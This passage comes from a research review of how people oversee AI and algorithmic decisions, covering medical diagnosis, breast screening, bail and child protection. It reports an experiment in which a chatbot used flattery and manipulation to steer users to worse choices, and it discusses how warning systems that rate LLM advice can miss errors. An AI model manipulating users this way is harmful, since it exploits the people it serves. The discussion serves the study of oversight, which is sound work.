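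This is harder in a conversation because the system's list influences what the doctor proposes next, which makes past cases an unreliable guide. Noorani and colleagues therefore adjust the cut-offs after each case, once the true answer is known. Their method kept both kinds of error at the chosen rates in simulated medical conversations and in a study of crowdworkers solving picture puzzles. Tightening or loosening the error limits also changed people's accuracy predictably.

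However, the guarantee covers only the list, and the doctor can still choose the wrong entry. It also requires learning the correct answer after every case, which is normal for puzzles but uncommon in medicine. In Spitzer and colleagues' study of radiologists, a plain list of five diagnoses did harm, possibly because it looked complete. A prediction set comes with a stated rate at which it will be incomplete, though nobody has shown here that radiologists would take that rate into account.

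### Breast screening in Sweden

The main field test of sorting cases for human review is a Swedish trial of breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to screening with a model. The model sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

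AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that sorting mammograms with a model reduced screen reading by 44%. If that figure counts readings, about 88% of the mammograms in the model group had one reader and 12% had two.

Screening was no less accurate with the model. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, was 80.5% with the model and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

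The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the model and 1.76 without it, a 12% reduction. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that the rate wouldn't rise by more than 20%, and the result meets that standard, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. That range also includes no change, so the 12% reduction could easily be due to chance. The model group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), though the trial wasn't designed to test that difference.

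The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with the model and 260 without it, which fits the 29% increase that AuntMinnieEurope reports. The improvement in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because screening found nearly 80 more cancers with the model, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the interval afterwards. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which makes it less likely that most of the additional cancers were harmless. Longer follow-up would show how much the women benefited from earlier diagnosis.

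Because the model both sorted the mammograms and supported detection, the trial can't show how much each contributed. The reduction in work must come largely from sorting, since detection support doesn't reduce the number of readers. The additional cancers found could be due to the detection support, to the way the model assigned second readers, or to both. A third group, in which radiologists read sorted mammograms without detection support, would have separated the two effects.

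The trial also did not test full deferral, in which the model clears the easiest mammograms by itself. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the model's output determined whether a second one did. The results are strong evidence that one or two radiologists with this model can replace two without it. However, they don't include the model's accuracy on its own, so they don't show how many of its errors the radiologists caught.

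## Getting reviewers to look harder

Routing determines which cases a reviewer sees, but not how carefully she looks at them. Some designs try to make her more careful while she works on a case, for instance by requiring her to think before she can accept the model's answer or by warning her when a prediction looks doubtful.

### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing is a procedure that interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person think the case through. Doctors used it long before they had AI, through checklists, pauses before settling on a diagnosis, and requirements to rule out an alternative. It is based on dual-process theory in psychology, which holds that people make most decisions by fast habit and only occasionally use slow analysis, because it takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that people form a general impression of how good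 a model is and follow or ignore it accordingly, seldom weighing each of its explanations. If that is right, better explanations won't help until something makes people engage with them.

Their experiment had 199 online workers look at photos of meals, pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each, and choose a replacement that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI system made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one forcing design, participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

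When the system had picked the wrong ingredient, participants found the right one 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without it. People who had no AI help found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Over all the meals, though, accuracy was about the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without it. These figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the system was right. If both effects held elsewhere, forcing would improve overall accuracy only with a model that was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Forcing could still be worthwhile with a more accurate model if the errors it prevented were much more harmful than the ones it added.

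Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. When the system was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An organisation that adopts forcing should therefore expect its staff to look for ways around it.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, or have a high "need for cognition". *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt that prompts to reflect will work for everyone. But the evidence for the difference is mixed. When the system was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition and from 3% to 6% among the rest. The share of answers with the right ingredient rose almost equally, from 8% to 29% in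 the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second.

Showing only part of an explanation is a milder kind of forcing, because people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People can check a suggested path or correction themselves, so hiding part of the explanation probably removed useful information.

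### What happens to the first answer

Having people answer first is easy to build into software, but it only helps if they then make good use of their own answer, and some people abandon a right answer when they see the model's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness testimony. In one of the three cases, a fictitious AI system contradicted the testimony. Among participants who judged that case before seeing the system's assessment, 66% were right at first and 43% were right after seeing it. The 43% was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the assessment first. Only 17% of all participants adopted the wrong assessment outright, but about 45% settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, so a wrong prediction can apparently do harm even when few people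 accept it.

Other people hold on to their first answer whether it is right or wrong. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays for 33 possible findings. Those who made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI system's output changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, which was 5% of the judgments on which they and the system had disagreed. When the system was wrong about findings that radiologists usually agree on, this group was right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the radiologists who saw its output immediately. When the system was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. These differences are small, and the groups had only eight and 11 members.

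*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) reports that pathologists were largely unwilling to adopt advice that contradicted their first judgment, whether or not it was correct. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when these matched their own judgment. Reviewers who have already committed to an answer may therefore use the model mainly to confirm it.

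The extra work can also have side effects. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), having people write their own response first didn't protect them from the AI system's errors, and they relied on the system more once they no longer had to do this. The paper suggests requiring this step only when the system isn't highly confident.

### Heart sounds and a failing model

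In a November 2026 experiment, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether forcing helps people notice that a model has started to fail (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). They had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

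Participants read beforehand that the AI system assisting them was 96% accurate. In fact, the researchers had edited its recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, then none. Half the participants saw each recommendation before they heard the sound. The others classified the sound and rated their confidence first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer.

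With the system's help, participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block of ten and 58% in the last. They didn't outperform both the system alone and unaided participants in any block. In the first, they did worse than the system, and in the other three they did better than the system but worse than unaided participants. The researchers measured unaided accuracy from the first answers of the group that judged before seeing the recommendation.

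Answering first didn't help. The two groups did about equally well overall, but in the last block those who answered first classified 52% of the sounds correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The pattern across blocks differed between the groups by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.037). But each group had only 24 people, who classified ten sounds each in that block, so the result is better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it does harm.

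Only six participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves when they should have doubted the system. In the group that answered first, unaided accuracy didn't decline significantly, but confidence in the unaided answers fell faster than trust in the system. This could be a reasonable reaction. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of sounds correctly, and her errors are independent of the system's. She will disagree with the system on about 30% of sounds if it is 90% accurate, and on about 50% if it is 50% accurate. Nobody tells her who was right. If she believes the system is 96% accurate, she should conclude that she was wrong in about 90% of the disagreements, so the more often the system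 fails, the less accurate she will think she is.

The experiment's blocks always came in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. The system went from 90% accuracy to 0% within 40 cases, whereas real malfunctions are often subtler or intermittent. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, so they can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the wrong recommendations. Tiredness or the mismatch alone is unlikely to have caused the decline, because participants' unaided accuracy stayed steady. Participants had no patient to examine and no specific training in overseeing the system.

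The table shows how often people were right when the model was wrong in four of these experiments.

| Experiment | Without forcing | With forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues (meals, three forcing designs) | 8% | 27% |
| *Who Goes First?* (animal X-rays) | 62% | 66% |
| Agudo and colleagues (criminal cases) | 34% | 43% |
| Schlicker and colleagues (heart sounds, last block) | 65% | 52% |

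Forcing clearly helped only in the first experiment, where online workers hardly ever corrected an error without it. The two experiments with medical professionals give little reason to expect as large a benefit for experts.

### A warning about one case

A trial from June 2026 had a better result with a different approach. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 72 physicians who had training in using AI. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. As a nudge, a random half also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light.

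Three language models from different developers produced the rating. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if their average confidence in the recommendation was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the nudge helped only on the three cases with errors, it raised scores on those by about 15 points. In the team's first trial, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points over all six cases, so the nudge may make up for roughly half of such a loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and participants.

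Every physician in the nudge group received both parts, so the trial can't show which one worked. The warning seems more likely, because a physician can't tell from an average accuracy figure which recommendation to doubt, and in the heart-sound experiment the 96% figure may have made matters worse.

A warning about a specific case can give the reviewer new information, while a general demand to think only helps her use what she already knows. A doctor who can't hear a faint murmur won't hear it by thinking longer. Unlike a general demand, a warning can also make checking more worthwhile. Stanford HAI describes research suggesting that people over-rely on AI less when the effort and benefits of checking change. Suppose ten of a model's 100 predictions are wrong. If a reviewer has to think hard about all of them, one in ten of the predictions she checks is wrong. If a warning system correctly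 classifies 80% of the wrong predictions and 80% of the right ones, it flags eight wrong predictions and 18 right ones, so almost one in three flagged predictions is wrong.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) compared a warning with and without forcing, though not in a professional setting. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other manipulative techniques to steer them, for example towards a more expensive, lower-rated hotel. Without any protection, participants followed 71.7% of its recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either other figure. With 30 people per group, the experiment can't show that writing a response made the warning less effective, but there was no sign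 that it helped.

Some cues about a specific case don't work. In one of the comparison designs in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the AI system's own confidence when it was uncertain, and they did no better than with an explanation alone. A warning from a separate source may be more useful, because a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

#### When the warning is wrong

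Warnings are also sometimes wrong, and testing can make them look more reliable than they are. The classifier behind *AI Watchdog*'s warnings agreed with the researchers' script 92% of the time when they selected it, but only about 80% during the experiment.

In the example with 100 predictions, the warning system misses two of the ten errors, and the reviewer may take the lack of a warning as a sign that those predictions are safe. Suppose that she catches four of the ten errors without warnings. With warnings, she catches 70% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the unflagged ones, or about six in total. If the system flagged only five of the ten errors, she would catch four at the same rates, so the warnings would not help. If the 18 false alarms lead her to override just two correct predictions that she would otherwise have accepted, they cancel out the gain from the system that flags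 eight errors.

The nudge trial probably tested the warnings under favourable conditions. Researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations, so the rating models had a good chance of detecting them. When a model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar data may make the same one and give the advice a green light. The risk is greater if the model giving the advice also helps to rate it, and the registration lists GPT-5.1 as one of the three rating models. A hospital that wants to use such a system should find out how often wrong advice from the model it uses gets a green light.

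### Training, planted errors and second readers

Teaching people about AI's weaknesses in general terms has had modest results. Flawed advice misled the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial despite their training. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which procedures used at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. More practical courses are being developed. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then used a web application with a chatbot.

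Training with feedback goes further, because the trainee judges real cases with the model's help and then learns the right answers. This would have resolved the uncertainty in the heart-sound experiment. A doctor who learned after the second block that the system had been wrong on four of ten sounds would have had no reason to blame herself for every disagreement. However, most of the evidence for feedback comes from lay people, who learn a model's accuracy within a few rounds. It doesn't show that professionals would still catch errors months later.

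Everyday work rarely provides such feedback, since the truth may emerge years later or never. Airports get around this problem with security software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then tells the screener whether she caught them. An organisation could do the same with a model by replacing some of its correct predictions with wrong ones.

Suppose a hospital's model makes five errors in 1,000 cases a month. Even if the hospital discovered all five, it would learn little about how well its reviewer catches errors. If it planted 20 more and she caught 12, it could estimate her detection rate at 60%, give or take about 20 percentage points. Errors would also become five times as common, which might keep her more alert but might also make her override more correct predictions.

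The software has to withdraw a planted error before it affects a patient. This is easier when results take effect only after approval than when a doctor acts on them immediately. The planted errors must also resemble the model's own, or reviewers will learn to catch only crude fakes. Schlicker and colleagues also planted errors, as did Qazi and colleagues in both of their trials, but to measure people's performance in a single session. Neither group tested whether regular planting keeps reviewers watchful, so the case for using it with predictive models still rests largely on the analogy with airports.

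Another option is to add a second reviewer. If two reviewers each catch 40% of a model's errors independently, together they will catch 64%. But two reviewers who have both seen a wrong prediction may miss the error for the same reason. The radiologists in *Who Goes First?* agreed with each other more when they saw the AI system's output immediately. The second reviewer should therefore judge the case without seeing the prediction or the first reviewer's answer.

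Two readers will also raise more unjustified objections than one, so someone has to settle disagreements. Hospitals that already use two readers for mammograms know how to organise this, but the Swedish screening trial didn't measure how many of a model's errors a second reader would catch. Second readers are expensive, so they make most sense for cases where an error would do the most harm.

### When the model criticises the reviewer

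A model can also comment on the reviewer's reasoning. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, list where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician, and criticise each proposed diagnosis. Clinicians could then discuss the case with it. This was the trial in which clinicians scored 85% when the model went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% without the model.

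Some of the improvement was in the most important decisions, the final diagnosis and next steps. Among clinicians who gave their own analysis first, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model and fell in 12. Those who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on them (p = 0.026), which is further evidence that answering first doesn't reliably help experts.

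Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gains, because an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't randomly assign anyone to ordinary GPT-4. The 75% came from the first answers of clinicians who later consulted the model, so part of their improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time.

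A less obvious flaw in the critique was that the model's analysis, which was supposed to be independent, was influenced by the clinician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't. A clinician could easily mistake this overlap for independent support. Software could prevent the problem by completing the model's analysis before giving it the clinician's.

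Even an independent critique mainly exposes the clinician's errors. The model scored about 90% by itself, and nobody planted mistakes in its advice, so the trial offers little evidence about whether clinicians would notice when the critique was wrong. A hospital could test this by repeating the trial with flawed critiques in some cases.

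## Overrides in courts and child protection

Officials who override a risk score often don't find out whether they were right, unlike researchers who plant an error in a model's advice and know the correct answer. If a judge releases a defendant, the court can see whether he returns for his hearings and whether the police arrest him again. If she detains him, nobody learns what he would have done. This gap, called the selective labels problem, makes harsh overrides, such as detaining a defendant whom the score rated low risk, especially hard to evaluate.

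The missing outcomes can determine a study's findings. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared bail judges with an algorithm in a city that released 83% of defendants before trial. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

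Decisions can also change outcomes. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, sort defendants into four groups by what they would do with and without cash bail, a sum that a defendant must deposit before release. "Safe" defendants would not reoffend either way, "hopeless" ones would reoffend either way, "preventable" ones would reoffend only without bail, and "backlash" ones only with it. A risk score predicts what happens without bail, so it can't distinguish preventable defendants from hopeless ones, although bail would keep only the preventable ones from reoffending. Similarly, in child protection, if a social worker's visit prevents an injury, the prediction that prompted the visit will look like a false alarm.

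Randomised trials solve part of the problem, because they can measure whether a score makes judges more accurate. Suppose a court shows judges a score in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and withholds it in another 1,000. About the same number of defendants in each group would behave well if released without bail, though nobody knows that number. If judges release 600 such people without bail when they don't have the score and 620 when they do, they needlessly demand bail from about 20 fewer people with the score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) use this reasoning in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, but they could estimate only a range for how judges compare with the score alone.

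### Judges who override

Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required risk assessment in bail decisions. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, analysed more than a million criminal cases from the state. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. After accounting for regional trends, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

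Judges in Virginia also used risk scores less over time, according to a study by Stevenson and Doleac, as summarized in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). Higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient towards young defendants whose scores were high. This leniency isn't necessarily a mistake, because a judge may believe that a young offender is likely to reoffend and still think that he deserves less punishment.

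Bail judges have a narrower task, which makes their overrides easier to assess. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law required judges to release most defendants and to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases, and judges overrode that recommendation 54% of the time. They overrode release recommendations only 12% of the time, but release recommendations were so much more common that harsh overrides (to detain) slightly outnumbered lenient ones (to release).

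A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if she is good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed from releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. This required estimating how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and for that they relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. When a judge releases nearly everyone below a given score, the outcomes for almost all of that group can be observed. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges to a release rate of 100%.

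On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, which suggests that judges didn't look unskilled merely because they had different priorities, such as preventing violent crime. The findings still depend on the extrapolation being accurate. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to identify the best 10% reliably, so a court couldn't use them to let only its best judges override the algorithm.

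### Two trials with opposite disagreements

In Dane County, Wisconsin, the algorithm appeared to do worse than the human decision-maker. The county used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants using their age and criminal history. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave the commissioner, the official in charge of first hearings, access to the PSA in only a randomly selected half of those hearings.

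Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Decisions matched the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when the commissioner saw it, but they were no more accurate. If the county had followed the recommendations automatically, it would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the commissioner did. The open-source language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the commissioner when given the same facts.

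In Imai and colleagues' trial of the PSA, which covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, the pattern of disagreement was reversed, with judges much harsher than the tool. The judges decided from the paperwork alone, without a hearing. The published counts imply the following rates.

| | Judge demanded bail when the PSA recommended release without it | Judge released without bail when the PSA recommended against it |
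|---|---|---|
| Dane County, PSA hidden | 15% | 57% |
| Dane County, PSA shown | 11% | 48% |
| Utah, PSA hidden | 80% | 15% |
| Utah, PSA shown | 72% | 16% |

Most of these decisions would probably have been the same without the tool. The Dane County commissioner went against recommendations for bail 48% of the time when they were shown, but would have done so 57% of the time if they had been hidden. A high override rate may therefore show only that a court's policy differs from the one built into the tool, not that judges spotted anything unusual about particular defendants.

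The Dane County results seem to conflict with Angelova and colleagues' findings because the two studies made different comparisons. The PSA recommended bail in about 36% of the Dane County cases, and the commissioner demanded it in about 25%. Only about 5% of defendants went on to face a new violent charge. If the aim is to demand bail only from those defendants, a rule that demands it from 36 people in 100 must be wrong about at least 31 of them. The commissioner could make fewer errors than that rule just by demanding bail less often. Angelova and colleagues removed this advantage by holding the release rate fixed. The Dane County result is therefore a good argument against following the county's recommendations automatically, but it is weak evidence on whether the commissioner ranked defendants by risk better than the scores did.

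*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported on the full trial. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new crime, the commissioner released 45% without bail when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. Yet 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group committed new crimes before their cases ended. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

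Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The PSA may have been poor at telling high-risk defendants from low-risk ones in Dane County, and bail may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave without bail but not with it. If so, demanding bail from 13 more defendants in every 100 would change the behaviour of less than one. A trial with a few thousand cases would almost certainly miss that, so this one can't rule out small effects on crime. The first published evaluation also covered only a single judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) note in *Better Together?*, so the early results may reflect that judge's habits.

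A wider review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that AI decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In many courts, then, the weak effect of risk scores on decisions may be a more immediate problem than judges deferring to them.

### Race and selective use

A risk score that treats groups equally can still lead to unequal decisions if people follow it more readily for some defendants than for others. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested this in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), a laboratory experiment in which online workers predicted whether defendants would miss court or face a new arrest. People who saw the score made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and they couldn't judge how accurate they or the score had been. In response to the score, they also tended to raise their predictions more for Black defendants and lower them more for white defendants.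 In a second experiment that year, on bail and lending, Green and Chen varied how they presented the score, but participants' responses to it were biased in every condition.

These participants had no legal training, and their decisions didn't affect anyone's freedom. Grimon and Mills doubt that online experiments carry over to complex public services. The Dane County data don't show the same pattern. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the trial, found no substantial effect on racial differences. It also found some evidence that the PSA led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores.

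Judges can also use a score selectively without overriding it. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large American criminal courts said they cited scores when the scores helped justify a punitive decision. A judge who mentions high scores that support detention but not low ones may be using the tool mainly to defend conclusions she has already reached. Override rates would capture only part of this selective use, because citing a score she agrees with isn't an override.

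### A faulty score in Allegheny County

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether the agency should investigate the report ("screen it in"). The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps by predicting how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home later. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so workers saw wrong scores.

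*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines whether workers overrode the tool when a fault caused it to display wrong scores. They were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes how workers screened in some reports with low scores because of their experience and information from other sources.

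The workers could have produced this result without recognising that the scores were faulty. Someone who ignored the tool completely would also depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones, because her own judgment would agree with the right ones more often. The workers weren't ignoring it completely, since their decisions changed after the county introduced it. But the study is better evidence that they kept making their own judgments than that they noticed the faulty scores.

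The workers were also well placed to resist this particular fault because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge, the family's correct history was still available in the agency's data system. If the records themselves had been wrong, the workers would have been much less likely to notice. The study also doesn't show that workers can catch errors the model makes with correct inputs.

#### A dispute about racial disparities

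Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) analyzed four years of decisions at the same agency. They estimated that following the tool automatically would have produced a 20% disparity between screen-in rates for Black and white children. With workers making the decisions, the disparity was 9%. Workers said in interviews that they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites this as evidence that workers reduced a biased tool's disparities by overriding its errors.

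The county later sent the researchers an updated dataset and different instructions for preparing it. They repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) and reported that the main finding held, though some minor results changed.

It is harder to decide what the workers' decisions should be compared with. The tool never made these decisions alone, so the 20% figure describes a policy that the county didn't use. Grimon and Mills cite two other evaluations in which racial disparities in child protection decreased after agencies started using algorithms. These findings are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result, since workers could be fairer than the tool and also fairer with it than without it. A smaller disparity also doesn't prove that decisions were better. Workers could narrow the gap by dropping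 needless investigations of Black families or by missing Black children who were in danger, and screening rates alone don't show which happened.

### A trial that followed the children

Grimon and Mills largely avoided the selective labels problem by measuring harm in Colorado hospital records, which include children whose families the agency never investigated. In their randomised trial (N = 4,681), teams of about five child protection workers decided which reports to investigate. For a random subset of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. They consulted the score in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to ignore it.

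Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when teams had access to the tool for their cases. With the tool, the teams investigated more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall or more children with high scores. This result is unusual among field studies because it shows better outcomes for the people affected, rather than just more agreement with the tool.

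To explain the results, Grimon and Mills examined the teams' discussion notes. Teams with the tool seemed to pay more attention to information it didn't use, such as changes in a family's circumstances. The score summarised much of the family's past record, which may have freed workers to think about what the new allegation added. The benefits were concentrated in complex cases. This explanation fits the results, but the trial didn't test it separately, for example by giving some teams a plain summary of the family's history without a score.

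The trial had no algorithm-only group because the agency couldn't legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done by itself, and concluded that workers with the tool probably did better. If so, this is a case of complementarity, although the evidence is an estimate rather than a direct comparison.

Grimon and Mills found that workers with the tool also investigated fewer Black children with low risk scores, without a clear increase in harm. However, only 4% of the children in the sample were Black. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but none of the reductions was statistically significant by the usual standard.

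### What made overrides useful

In Angelova and colleagues' study, the judges who beat the algorithm and those who didn't overrode it about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on the facts that the algorithm used. The difference seems to lie in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the worse judges also put too much weight on weak predictors, such as an out-of-state address. Both groups received the same kind of report on each defendant, so a judge needs both information that the model lacks and an understanding of which parts of it are predictive.

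Experience alone doesn't seem to teach this. The better and worse judges had similar years of experience, although the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. One likely reason is that judges get poor feedback. A judge may hear about a defendant who commits a crime after release, but she can't learn whether a defendant she detained would have behaved well if released.

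The feedback that does reach judges can make their decisions worse. After hearing the case of a defendant accused of committing a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, the less accurate judges became much more likely to detain other people the algorithm rated low-risk. Misconduct rates didn't detectably change. A regular report comparing how each judge's released defendants behaved with how those the algorithm would have released behaved might help correct this, but none of these studies tested one.

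The role of time is less clear. Bail hearings in Angelova and colleagues' study generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges had usually made up their minds beforehand. The child protection teams also had only minutes per report, but they looked up information and discussed it together. This may have helped, since the tool improved fairness more in larger teams. But the two settings differ in so many ways that we can't tell from them how much extra time would help a bail judge.

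Judges can face informal penalties for departing from a score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and defendant misconduct changed little. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice has more to explain if that person then commits a crime, and the consequences for the judge are worse around an election.

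Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some bail cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges risk less blame for a lenient decision that proves to be a mistake if they followed the algorithm. If that is right, the choice of recommendation can change decisions even when judges learn nothing new about the defendant from it.

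Workers in Allegheny County overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, so requiring approval doesn't necessarily prevent justified overrides, and it may discourage careless ones. Such requirements are more dangerous when they apply to only one kind of override. If judges must justify releasing a high-risk defendant but not detaining a low-risk one, they will have a reason to detain too many people, regardless of how risky they believe those people are.

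### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, but its automated estimates took effect without meaningful review. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

The scheme did this with "income averaging", a simple calculation that spreads a person's income evenly over a longer period. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. Because benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, she seems to have received money she wasn't entitled to, although she correctly reported earning nothing. The method is accurate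 for people with a steady income, but many people claim benefits because their income varies.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the Commission's description of the scheme as a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

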